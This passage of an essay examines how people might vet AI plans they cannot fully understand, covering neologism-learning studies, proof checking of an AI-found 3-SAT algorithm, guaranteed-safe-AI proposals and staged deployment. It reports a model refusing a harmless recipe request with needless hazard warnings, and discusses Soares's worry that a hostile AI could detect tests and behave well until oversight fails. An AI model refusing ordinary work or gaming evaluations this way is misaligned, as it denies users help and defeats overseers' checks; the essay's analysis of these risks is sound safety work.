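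Both of these words conveyed a human concept to a machine, but an operator needs to learn the machine's concepts. For that, Hewitt and colleagues trained a word on Gemma's own idea of a good response. They had the model score several of its answers to each question, then used the highest- and lowest-scoring ones as examples. When they asked for responses that were "extremely" good in this sense, Gemma rated them 3.8 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.2 for "extremely not" good ones. The difference is small, but the word helped show that refusals were often the answers Gemma scored lowest. When asked for an extremely not-good tiramisu recipe, the model refused and warned about hazardous ingredients.

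### Asking a model what a new word means

In a follow-up paper, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) asked the model Gemma to explain its new words. After they trained one word to produce wrong answers, Gemma described such answers as having "a lack of complete, coherent, or meaningful answers". The training used examples of wrong answers but no descriptions of them.

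To check a description, the researchers put it in the prompt instead of the new word and measured whether it had the same effect. Gemma gave an odd synonym, "lack", for a word they had trained to produce single-sentence answers. When they asked for "a lack answer", the average length of Gemma's responses fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash also gave much shorter answers, although nobody had taught it the new word.

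The researchers call "lack" a machine-only synonym for "brief". This test shows only that the words affect the model in the right way, so a description can pass it and still mislead a person. An operator who read that a plan was "lack" would not know that it meant "brief".

Most later work has used new words to control models. For example, *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026) tied harmful behaviour to a new word during training, then removed the word so that users couldn't type it. *Skill Neologisms* (Berthon, Astorga and van der Schaar, 2026) found that trained words could work together with skills absent from the words' training. These properties are useful, but they don't show that a person has learned anything.

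### Could a long description do the same job?

The opposing view is that people already have all the words they need. On this view, people often extend their knowledge by combining familiar ideas into a longer description, so researchers should look for ways to translate machine concepts into ordinary language. Hewitt and colleagues concede that this may be possible but cumbersome. They add that long descriptions are hard to combine, while a short word like "house" can become part of "houseboat" or "courthouse".

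The follow-up experiments mostly favour descriptions, at least for simple concepts. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues measured how far each method moved the model from its normal behaviour to the behaviour in the training examples. A score of 100% means the model matched the examples, and a higher score means it went further.

| Concept | New word | Long description | Best single synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
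| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| One-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusals | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

The new words have a higher average only because of one concept, "frequent use of 'like'". Without it, the descriptions average 92% and the new words 90%. That concept is very easy to describe in English. Its description failed because the model hadn't clearly explained what it was doing, so the failure is little evidence of any limit in ordinary vocabulary.

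Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025), in *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, got a similar result with another model. For short answers, a plain English instruction scored 94.8% and a new word 95.5%. For answers suited to children, the instruction scored 85.7% and the new word 69.2%. When they asked the model to describe the child-friendly style, it sometimes made up words, such as "poornessily", which would have given an operator a second unfamiliar word to learn.

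The concepts in these tests began as English instructions, so it isn't surprising that English could describe them. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues also tested a less familiar concept, whether Gemini would assign a response a higher probability than a reference answer. Five examples in the prompt produced such responses 28% of the time, while a trained word did so 67% of the time. This concept is closer to one that only machines have, but people who can use the word to get these responses may still not know what makes a response more probable.

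An experiment by Berthon and colleagues helps explain when a short word is enough. They gave several language models either the name or a written description of an operation on binary digits, followed by three examples of it. For XOR, which gives 1 when two digits differ and 0 when they match, the name helped more than the description. For the opposite operation, XNOR, neither helped. "XOR" is about 15 times as common in text as "XNOR", so the models had probably been trained on enough uses of it for the name to trigger what they had learned.

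People are probably similar in this respect. A short word is useful to someone who has already learned the concept, but it isn't enough to learn the concept from. Operators would probably need a long description with many examples to learn the concept, and then a short word to follow a plan that mentions it a hundred times. None of these experiments measured whether a new word helps people understand a machine concept, which is the result that matters most for vetting.

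### Concepts people may never be able to learn

People might be unable to learn some concepts no matter how good the teaching is. Yudkowsky leaves open whether any useful domains are "conceptually closed" to people. He sets aside the trivial workaround in which a person with enough paper and time carries out by hand every step of a program that simulates a mind that does understand. That person would write down the right answers without learning what they meant, just as someone could work through AlphaZero's calculations in pencil without getting better at chess.

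The physicist David Deutsch argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that people can in principle understand anything that can be understood. On this view, people are limited only by speed and memory, and technology can extend both. The pencil example shows why more memory might not be enough, since a pencil lets a person complete a calculation without seeing the point of it. But good notation has helped mathematicians reason well about things nobody can visualise, such as ten-dimensional space.

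In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (2009), the philosopher Paul Humphreys calls a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if that person doesn't know all of its epistemically relevant elements, roughly the parts that bear on whether to trust the result. He calls it essentially epistemically opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible for them to know all those elements.

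By this definition, a process can be essentially opaque without involving a single unfamiliar concept. A large climate simulation might perform more additions and multiplications than anyone could check in a lifetime, even though each one is easy to check. So the fact that nobody can follow all of an AI's computation doesn't show that it has concepts people could never learn. Which elements are relevant also depends on what someone wants to know. An operator who wants to know whether some machines will stop copying themselves doesn't need to know everything about how the AI designed them.

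It would be hard to prove that people can never learn a concept, since a better teacher might succeed even if every student so far has failed. The AlphaZero study provides little evidence on this question because its filters kept only concepts that seemed teachable. People might also be able to learn a concept that the AI student failed to learn, or be unable to learn one that it learned easily.

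Operators may not need to settle whether a concept is closed to humans before making a particular decision. If they must decide on a plan next month and its central concept takes ten years to learn, they can't learn it in time either way. They could look for someone who is already close to understanding it, as Schut and colleagues did when they recruited world champions, but the other operators would then have to rely on that person's judgement.

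### Why using a concept is not enough to judge a plan

If the grandmasters had solved every puzzle after their lesson, they would have shown that they could use the concepts as AlphaZero does. But an operator deciding whether to let an AI carry out its plan also needs to know when the AI might be wrong.

In the chess test, an answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's choice. That standard is reasonable in chess because AlphaZero is much stronger than any human player, but it would be a bad way to train operators, who might learn to agree with the AI's mistakes. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* suggests that a model could teach a concept through examples and use quizzes to find gaps in a person's understanding. This might teach the concept well, but answers would still be graded against the model's own classifications, so people could get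 a perfect score by predicting what the AI would classify as safe without knowing whether it is safe.

People can also become skilled at using a mechanism before they know what else it does. Within months of the discovery of x-rays in 1895, doctors were using them to find bullets and broken bones, but they didn't understand x-rays well enough to judge the danger. Clarence Dally, who worked on x-ray equipment for Thomas Edison, developed cancer after repeated exposure and died in 1904. A chess move affects only the game, so mastering a chess concept doesn't involve looking for side effects of this kind.

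A plan may also combine several new concepts. Schut and colleagues looked for a single concept behind each of AlphaZero's plans but acknowledged that a plan may involve more than one. An operator who had learned two concepts separately could still miss what happens when a plan uses them together.

A better test would ask people to reject bad plans as well as find good ones. Researchers could have shown the grandmasters positions similar to the one with the queen sacrifice, but with Black's pawn still on its original square, so that the sacrifice loses. A player who had only learned to expect surprising sacrifices would probably approve it, while one who understood why the pawn mattered would not. Researchers could also plant flaws in scientific or engineering plans, but only flaws they already know how to recognise.

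## Approving a plan by tests or proofs without understanding it

Operators can sometimes judge a plan without learning its concepts, because they can show that it works without knowing how. They can try it on a few cases, simulate its effects, or check a proof that it meets their requirements. People already trust many things this way. In *Our Days Are Numbered* (2025), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, the computer scientist Lance Fortnow asks whether people board planes because they understand the physics or because air travel has a strong safety record.

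### Trials

In the 1840s, Vienna's general hospital had two maternity clinics and admitted women to them on alternate days. Doctors and medical students, who also dissected corpses, worked in the first clinic, and midwives worked in the second. In 1846, 11.4% of mothers in the first clinic died, mostly of childbed fever, compared with 2.8% in the second.

Ignaz Semmelweis was a doctor in the first clinic. A colleague of his died of a similar illness after a student accidentally pricked him with a knife during an autopsy. Semmelweis concluded that doctors were carrying something from the corpses to the mothers, and in May 1847 he made the doctors wash their hands in chlorinated lime. In April, 57 of 312 mothers in the first clinic had died (18.3%). In June, 6 of 268 died (2.2%), and in July, 3 of 250 (1.2%). In 1848 the death rate was about 1.3% in both clinics.

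Semmelweis blamed decaying matter from the corpses because he didn't know about the bacteria responsible, and he chose chlorinated lime because it removed the smell. But his evidence that washing worked didn't depend on his theory. Women were assigned to a clinic by day of admission, so the mothers in the two clinics were probably similar, and the first clinic's extra deaths nearly disappeared once the washing began.

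Many doctors rejected Semmelweis's conclusion anyway. They mostly attributed childbed fever to a mixture of causes, such as bad air and imbalances in the mother's body, and invisible matter on clean-looking hands didn't fit that view. Accepting his conclusion also meant accepting that they had killed their own patients. Semmelweis hurt his case by not publishing a full account until 1861 and by calling his critics murderers. A reviewer who insisted on knowing the mechanism would also have had to reject hand-washing, and more mothers would have died.

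Drug regulators can approve a drug without knowing how it works. US law requires "substantial evidence" from well-controlled studies that a drug is effective, and the FDA also reviews its safety. The FDA's labelling rules require a section on the drug's mechanism, which must say if the mechanism is unknown. The label for lithium, which the FDA approved for mania in 1970, states that its mechanism as a mood stabiliser is unknown.

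Trials like these need many similar cases, and the harm has to show up while people can still stop. Even then, they can miss rare harms. If a harm affects a fraction p of patients, the chance of not seeing it among n patients is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n, so a drug that harms none of 3,000 patients in a trial could still plausibly harm one in 1,000.

Harms that take years to appear are harder to catch. For drugs intended for long-term use, an international guideline that the FDA has adopted recommends following at least 100 patients for a year. If none of them suffers a particular harm, the one-year risk of that harm could still be as high as 3%, and the trial provides almost no evidence about later years. From the 1940s until 1971, doctors gave pregnant women diethylstilbestrol, a synthetic oestrogen, to prevent miscarriages. Researchers then linked it to a rare vaginal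 cancer in the women's daughters, usually in their teens or early twenties. A trial that followed only the mothers would have missed these cancers, however many women took part.

But a trial can reveal a harm that no scientist could have predicted, because a patient's body responds to a drug through every mechanism that matters, including those nobody has thought of. This makes trials especially useful for judging plans that rely on undiscovered mechanisms.

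### Simulation

Some designs are too expensive to try out. Gravitational waves are tiny distortions of space produced by events such as black hole collisions, and physicists detect them with laser beams that travel along arms several kilometres long. *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors* (2023), by Mario Krenn, Yehonathan Drori and Rana Adhikari, describes how they used an algorithm to search for better detectors. A physics journal published the paper in 2025.

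The algorithm varied the arrangement of lasers, mirrors and other parts, and a simulation calculated how sensitive each arrangement would be. Some of the best designs looked nothing like physicists' own designs, but they could increase the volume of space a detector observes by a factor of up to 50. Because volume grows with the cube of distance, such a detector could detect sources up to about 3.7 times as far away.

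Physicists could take these scores seriously before they understood the designs, because the simulation used laws of optics and quantum mechanics that people had tested for decades. They then spent months working out why one design included an extra three-kilometre ring for the light. The ring reduced quantum noise, using an idea Russian physicists had proposed long before.

The detectors therefore use familiar physics in an unfamiliar arrangement. If a design depended on an effect missing from the simulation, its score could be badly wrong. In the 1990s Adrian Thompson, a researcher at the University of Sussex, used a search loosely modelled on evolution to configure a real chip so that it could tell two tones apart. The resulting circuit included cells with no wired connection to the output, but it stopped working properly when Thompson disabled them. It also did worse when he moved it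 to another part of the chip. A simulation of the chip's digital logic would have treated those cells as irrelevant, because it would have left out the physical effect that the circuit relied on.

A record of accurate predictions doesn't rule this out. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a review of AI systems that plan by predicting the consequences of their actions, concludes that predictive accuracy alone can't establish that such a system is safe. Errors can enter through the system's observations, memory or evaluation of outcomes and lead to unsafe decisions. An AI that searches a simulation for high-scoring plans is also more likely to run into the simulation's errors than someone who uses it to check ordinary designs.

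### A proof before an explanation

A proof can establish a result for every case, including cases nobody could test. In October 2026, AI systems refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which computer scientists had relied on for 27 years. People could check the refutation before they had a good explanation of it.

The hypothesis concerns a problem called 3-SAT. Given n on-off switches and a list of rules, the task is to find out whether any setting of the switches satisfies every rule. Each rule names a position for each of three switches and is satisfied if at least one of the three is in its named position. Trying every setting takes up to 2ⁿ attempts. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed that every algorithm would still need exponentially many steps, at least 2^(cn) for some fixed number c above zero.

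OpenAI and Anthropic announced on October 26 that their models had refuted the exponential time hypothesis by finding a faster algorithm. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) states that a Claude model found the core of its algorithm with no human input, in 14 million tokens of output. The website hosting the paper labels the level of human understanding as "some parts". OpenAI's first version was "completely unreadable", according to a *Science* report quoted in Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026), and a team spent ten days rewriting it.

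Both companies also produced proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Simpler proofs soon followed. By October 28, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had posted versions that gave up some of the algorithm's speed to make the argument easier to follow (Fortnow, *The Exponential Time Refutation*, 2026). A month later, Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass published an 18-page proof that requires no earlier results. They said the main ideas were their own but that they used ChatGPT extensively to explore and formalise them (quoted in Cook, *An elementary refutation of ETH*, 2026).

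People can also check a proof by hand without understanding it. In *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), Fortnow recalls that as a new graduate student he spent many hours on an early manuscript of a famous result, until he felt he had checked every step. When his adviser asked for the intuition behind it, he "had nothing". He didn't really understand the result until years later, when he and a colleague wrote a different proof.

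The simpler proofs suggest that an incomprehensible first version may later be replaced by one people can understand. But mathematicians could take their time working on them, and an operator who has to decide next week may have only the machine-checked version.

### What a proof checker leaves to people

Lean confirms that the steps of a proof lead to the theorem written in the file, but it can't confirm that this is the theorem people care about. Novaknown compares it to a calculator, which gets the arithmetic right but can't detect that somebody typed in the wrong sum. Anthropic likewise writes in its notes on its own proof that "no machine checks that this file says what the paper says."

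In OpenAI's case, the two did differ:

| | Time needed for 3-SAT with n switches |
|---|---|
| The hypothesis | At least 2^(cn), for some fixed c > 0 |
| OpenAI's paper | 2^O(n log log n / √log n) |
| OpenAI's Lean proof | 2^O(n (log log n)² / √log n) |

The Lean proof establishes a slower running time than the paper, but it still refutes the hypothesis. In both exponents, n is multiplied by a fraction that shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the exponent eventually falls below cn for any fixed positive c. When n has about a million binary digits, the fraction is about 0.02 in the paper and 0.39 in the Lean proof. When n has about a billion, the fractions are about 0.0009 and 0.03. These figures use base-2 logarithms and ignore the constant hidden in the O.

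This comparison has to be made by a person who understands what the hypothesis means. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, read OpenAI's Lean statement the day after the announcement and found that it correctly expressed the intended result, with the weaker bound. Another difference was that both companies' Lean proofs counted steps on a theoretical machine, while the papers counted them on a model of an ordinary computer. According to Novaknown, the independent researcher Carlos Toledo reported closing this gap on November 6, but noted that whether Lean's definition of the hypothesis matches the textbook "remains a reading, not a theorem".

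Writing a precise statement can take a surprising amount of work. In *Complexity and Lean* (2026), Fortnow discusses a well-known proof that relies on a computer being able to carry out some simple operations on strings of bits in a reasonable time. This step seemed so obvious that he left it out when he wrote about the proof the year before, but proving it in Lean is very complicated. The proof also needs nᵏ/2ⁿ to be less than 1, which can fail when n is small, so the Lean proof needs a separate argument for short inputs. If k is 3, for example, the condition holds for every n from 10 onwards but fails at n = 9.

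People also have to trust the checker. In *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), the security company Trail of Bits described a bug that let a few lines of Lean "prove" the theorem. A certain slice of text was empty by Lean's logical definition, but the compiled program returned the whole text. These results contradicted each other, and any statement can be proved from a contradiction. Lean's core checker was not at fault, because the false proof relied on an extra assumption that the compiled program was correct. Anyone could have found that assumption by asking Lean to list the ones the proof used. Lean's developers fixed the bug within days.

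Even a correct statement is easy to misread. Somebody who hears that AI has found a much faster algorithm for 3-SAT might wrongly expect it to speed up chip design. Szeider calculated that OpenAI's algorithm tries every possibility unless the problem has at least 2^131,071 variables and clauses. The observable universe contains only about 2^266 atoms, so the algorithm is no faster than brute force on any problem that fits in a computer. Fortnow also points out that it gives nothing new for some other well-known hard problems, such as finding the shortest route through a list of cities.

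### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want to require proofs for an AI's actions in the world. In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue that no AI can prove a falsehood, however intelligent it is. People could therefore demand a safety proof from an AI they don't understand or trust, and check it with a simple program. One widely used proof checker has only about 300 lines of code.

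Requiring a machine-checked proof would help with the problem of the persuasive textbook, where a hostile author has years to prepare an argument that will fool its reader. A proof checker only tests whether each step follows from fixed rules, so persuasive writing doesn't affect the result. Tegmark and Omohundro would let AI discover the methods, write the programs and find the proofs, while people, with AI assistance, would write the specification, which states precisely what the result has to achieve.

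*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) describes a family of such approaches, each with three components:

- a world model, which describes how the AI's actions affect its surroundings;
- a safety specification, which states what must or must not happen;
- a verifier, which produces a guarantee that the AI satisfies the specification according to the world model.

The guarantee can be a probability, such as a less than one in a million chance of violating the specification. The world model should include every future effect relevant to the specification, but it doesn't have to describe everything. Where it can't be exact, it should be cautious and allow for more possibilities than will actually occur.

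These methods are most convincing when people can define the failure precisely. Tegmark and Omohundro give the example of a computer that nobody can enter without valid credentials. They also mention seL4, an operating system core whose developers proved, with enormous effort, that it meets its specification. They go on to imagine AI that would produce biochemical designs only if the designs were "provably safe for humans", but nobody knows how to write that specification.

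Tegmark and Omohundro compare their proposal to drug approval, in which a company has to prove to experts that its drug is safe. But drug companies do this with trials that test the drug in people, whereas a mathematical proof applies only to the human body as the world model describes it.

### The vocabulary problem returns

The objection to using these methods for unfamiliar plans is that a world model limited to human concepts leaves out any mechanism people haven't discovered. If the model and the specification use the AI's concepts instead, people can't tell whether the model is accurate or whether the specification describes what they want.

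A proof that uses human concepts can fail to show that a good plan works, which is frustrating but safe. It can also show that a bad plan is harmless, because the model leaves out the harm. When chemists introduced chlorofluorocarbons as refrigerants around 1930, they were concerned about toxicity and flammability, and the new chemicals were low in both. A proof of safety based on the best model of the time could have been flawless and still missed the threat to the ozone layer, which scientists didn't work out until 1974.

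As an example with invented numbers, suppose a car-painting machine has a counter that starts at 30. The machine splits into two, each with a counter one lower, and the copies keep splitting in the same way until their counters reach zero. Let M(k) be the number of machines that eventually come from one machine with its counter at k. Then M(0) = 1 and M(k) = 2 × M(k − 1), which proves that the copying stops and that M(30) = 2³⁰, or about 1.07 billion.

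Suppose an undiscovered effect resets the counter to 30 in one split in a billion. Making 1.07 billion machines takes about 1.07 billion splits, so the chance of at least one reset is about 66%. A reset machine can produce another billion machines, with the same risk of further resets. The proof is still valid, but it applies only to machines whose counters never reset.

The designers could make the model more cautious by assuming that each counter resets as often as once in a million splits, and by giving each machine three counters, any of which can stop it. For the copying to go on too long, all three would have to reset somewhere along a line of 30 splits. If the resets are independent, the chance of this happening anywhere is at most 2³⁰ × (30/1,000,000)³, or about 3 in 100,000.

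That is an improvement, and it doesn't require anyone to know what causes the resets. But one unknown effect might reset all three counters at once, and then the calculation would be wrong. A model could allow for that too, but if it allows for every possible failure, no plan will pass. Somebody has to decide which possibilities to leave out, and that takes some understanding of the mechanism.

The AI could instead supply the world model, including whatever it has discovered. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that AI systems learn both a predictive model of their surroundings and a simplified symbolic version that a verifier can analyse. It cites work in which researchers could measure the error introduced by simplifying. Such measurements could help where the AI has plenty of experience, but they are less informative about an action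 nobody has taken before. The symbols would also need meanings that people understand. Otherwise, operators would learn very little from a guarantee that variable 1,383 stays below 0.2.

Christiano argued that unfamiliar events matter only through consequences people understand. If so, the specification could avoid the AI's concepts. Operators could require that nobody falls ill within ten years, for example, without mentioning tiny machines. But they would still need a model that correctly connects the machines to people's health, and they can't check that connection. They would also have to think of every consequence worth including. The hypothesis about 3-SAT was a much easier case because experts had agreed on its exact wording long before anyone had a proof.

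### Plans with no precedent

If operators can't check the world model, they might rely on the AI's record with similar plans. Soares doubts this approach, and he also doubts reviewing outputs. He didn't find it very reassuring that an AI had never killed everyone in a toy environment. He had not been able to think of any pivotal act with smaller, safe versions that people could learn from, and nobody had given him a concrete proposal he found realistic.

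He worries partly that the real attempt would differ too much from the tests. A method that works in a sealed laboratory can fail outdoors, just as Thompson's circuit failed elsewhere on the chip. He also worries that an AI clever enough to carry out such a plan could probably tell when it was being tested. A hostile AI would then have good reason to behave well until people could no longer stop it.

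The second worry applies when the AI controls later steps of the plan, or when a design includes anything that can respond to its circumstances. It doesn't apply to a drug molecule, which acts the same way whether or not a patient is in a trial. By contrast, Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software detected official emissions tests and turned on the full pollution controls only then. The cars passed these tests for years, but on the road, according to US regulators, some emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

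Soares's argument also depends on his expectation that early AGI could gain a decisive advantage over the rest of the world. He expects this partly because he thinks technologies such as molecular machines are possible and that what's mainly missing is enough intelligence to invent them. He acknowledges that many people expect a slower, smoother transition, but says he has trouble picturing one. If they are right, people would see many moderately ambitious plans succeed or fail before anyone had to approve a hugely ambitious one.

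### Working in stages

The usual reply is that operators can carry out many unprecedented plans in stages or make them reversible. For example, drug companies test a new drug on a few dozen people, then a few hundred, then thousands. Doctors give the first patients a low dose and watch them closely because no one has taken the drug before.

A small stage reveals some kinds of harm better than others. If the paint made by the car-painting machines were poisonous, the first ten cars would probably show it. But if resets happen once in a billion splits, a test that stopped at 32 machines would have about a 3 in 100 million chance of including one, and a test with a million machines only about a 0.1% chance. Operators could run both tests without seeing a reset and still face a 66% chance of one in the full run.

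It would be safer to make the machines depend on something only people can supply. In 2015 researchers at Harvard altered *E. coli* so that they needed an amino acid not found in nature. When the researchers tried to grow about 100 billion of the bacteria without it, they found no survivors. By the same calculation as for drug trials, fewer than about 3 in 100 billion should escape under those conditions. If the car-painting machines needed a similar ingredient, operators could stop the copying by cutting off the supply, even if they never learned why the counters were failing. They would need to test whether the machines could find a substitute, but that is a much narrower question than whether the whole plan is safe.

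If a harm might take ten years to appear, checking for it after each of a plan's five stages means waiting fifty years, and a company or government with rivals may not wait that long. Stopping a plan also doesn't necessarily undo its harm. Countries agreed to phase out chlorofluorocarbons in 1987, but a 2022 assessment backed by the United Nations projected that the ozone layer would not return to its 1980 condition until around 2040 over most of the world and around 2066 over Antarctica.

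Operators can ask the AI for a plan whose first stages are small and easy to reverse, and accept a worse result in return. That seems reasonable for painting cars or treating a disease. It is harder to ask for with the plans Soares has in mind, which are supposed to stop everybody else from building a dangerous AI. Such a plan, carried out at a tenth of its full scale, might only warn the people it was meant to stop.
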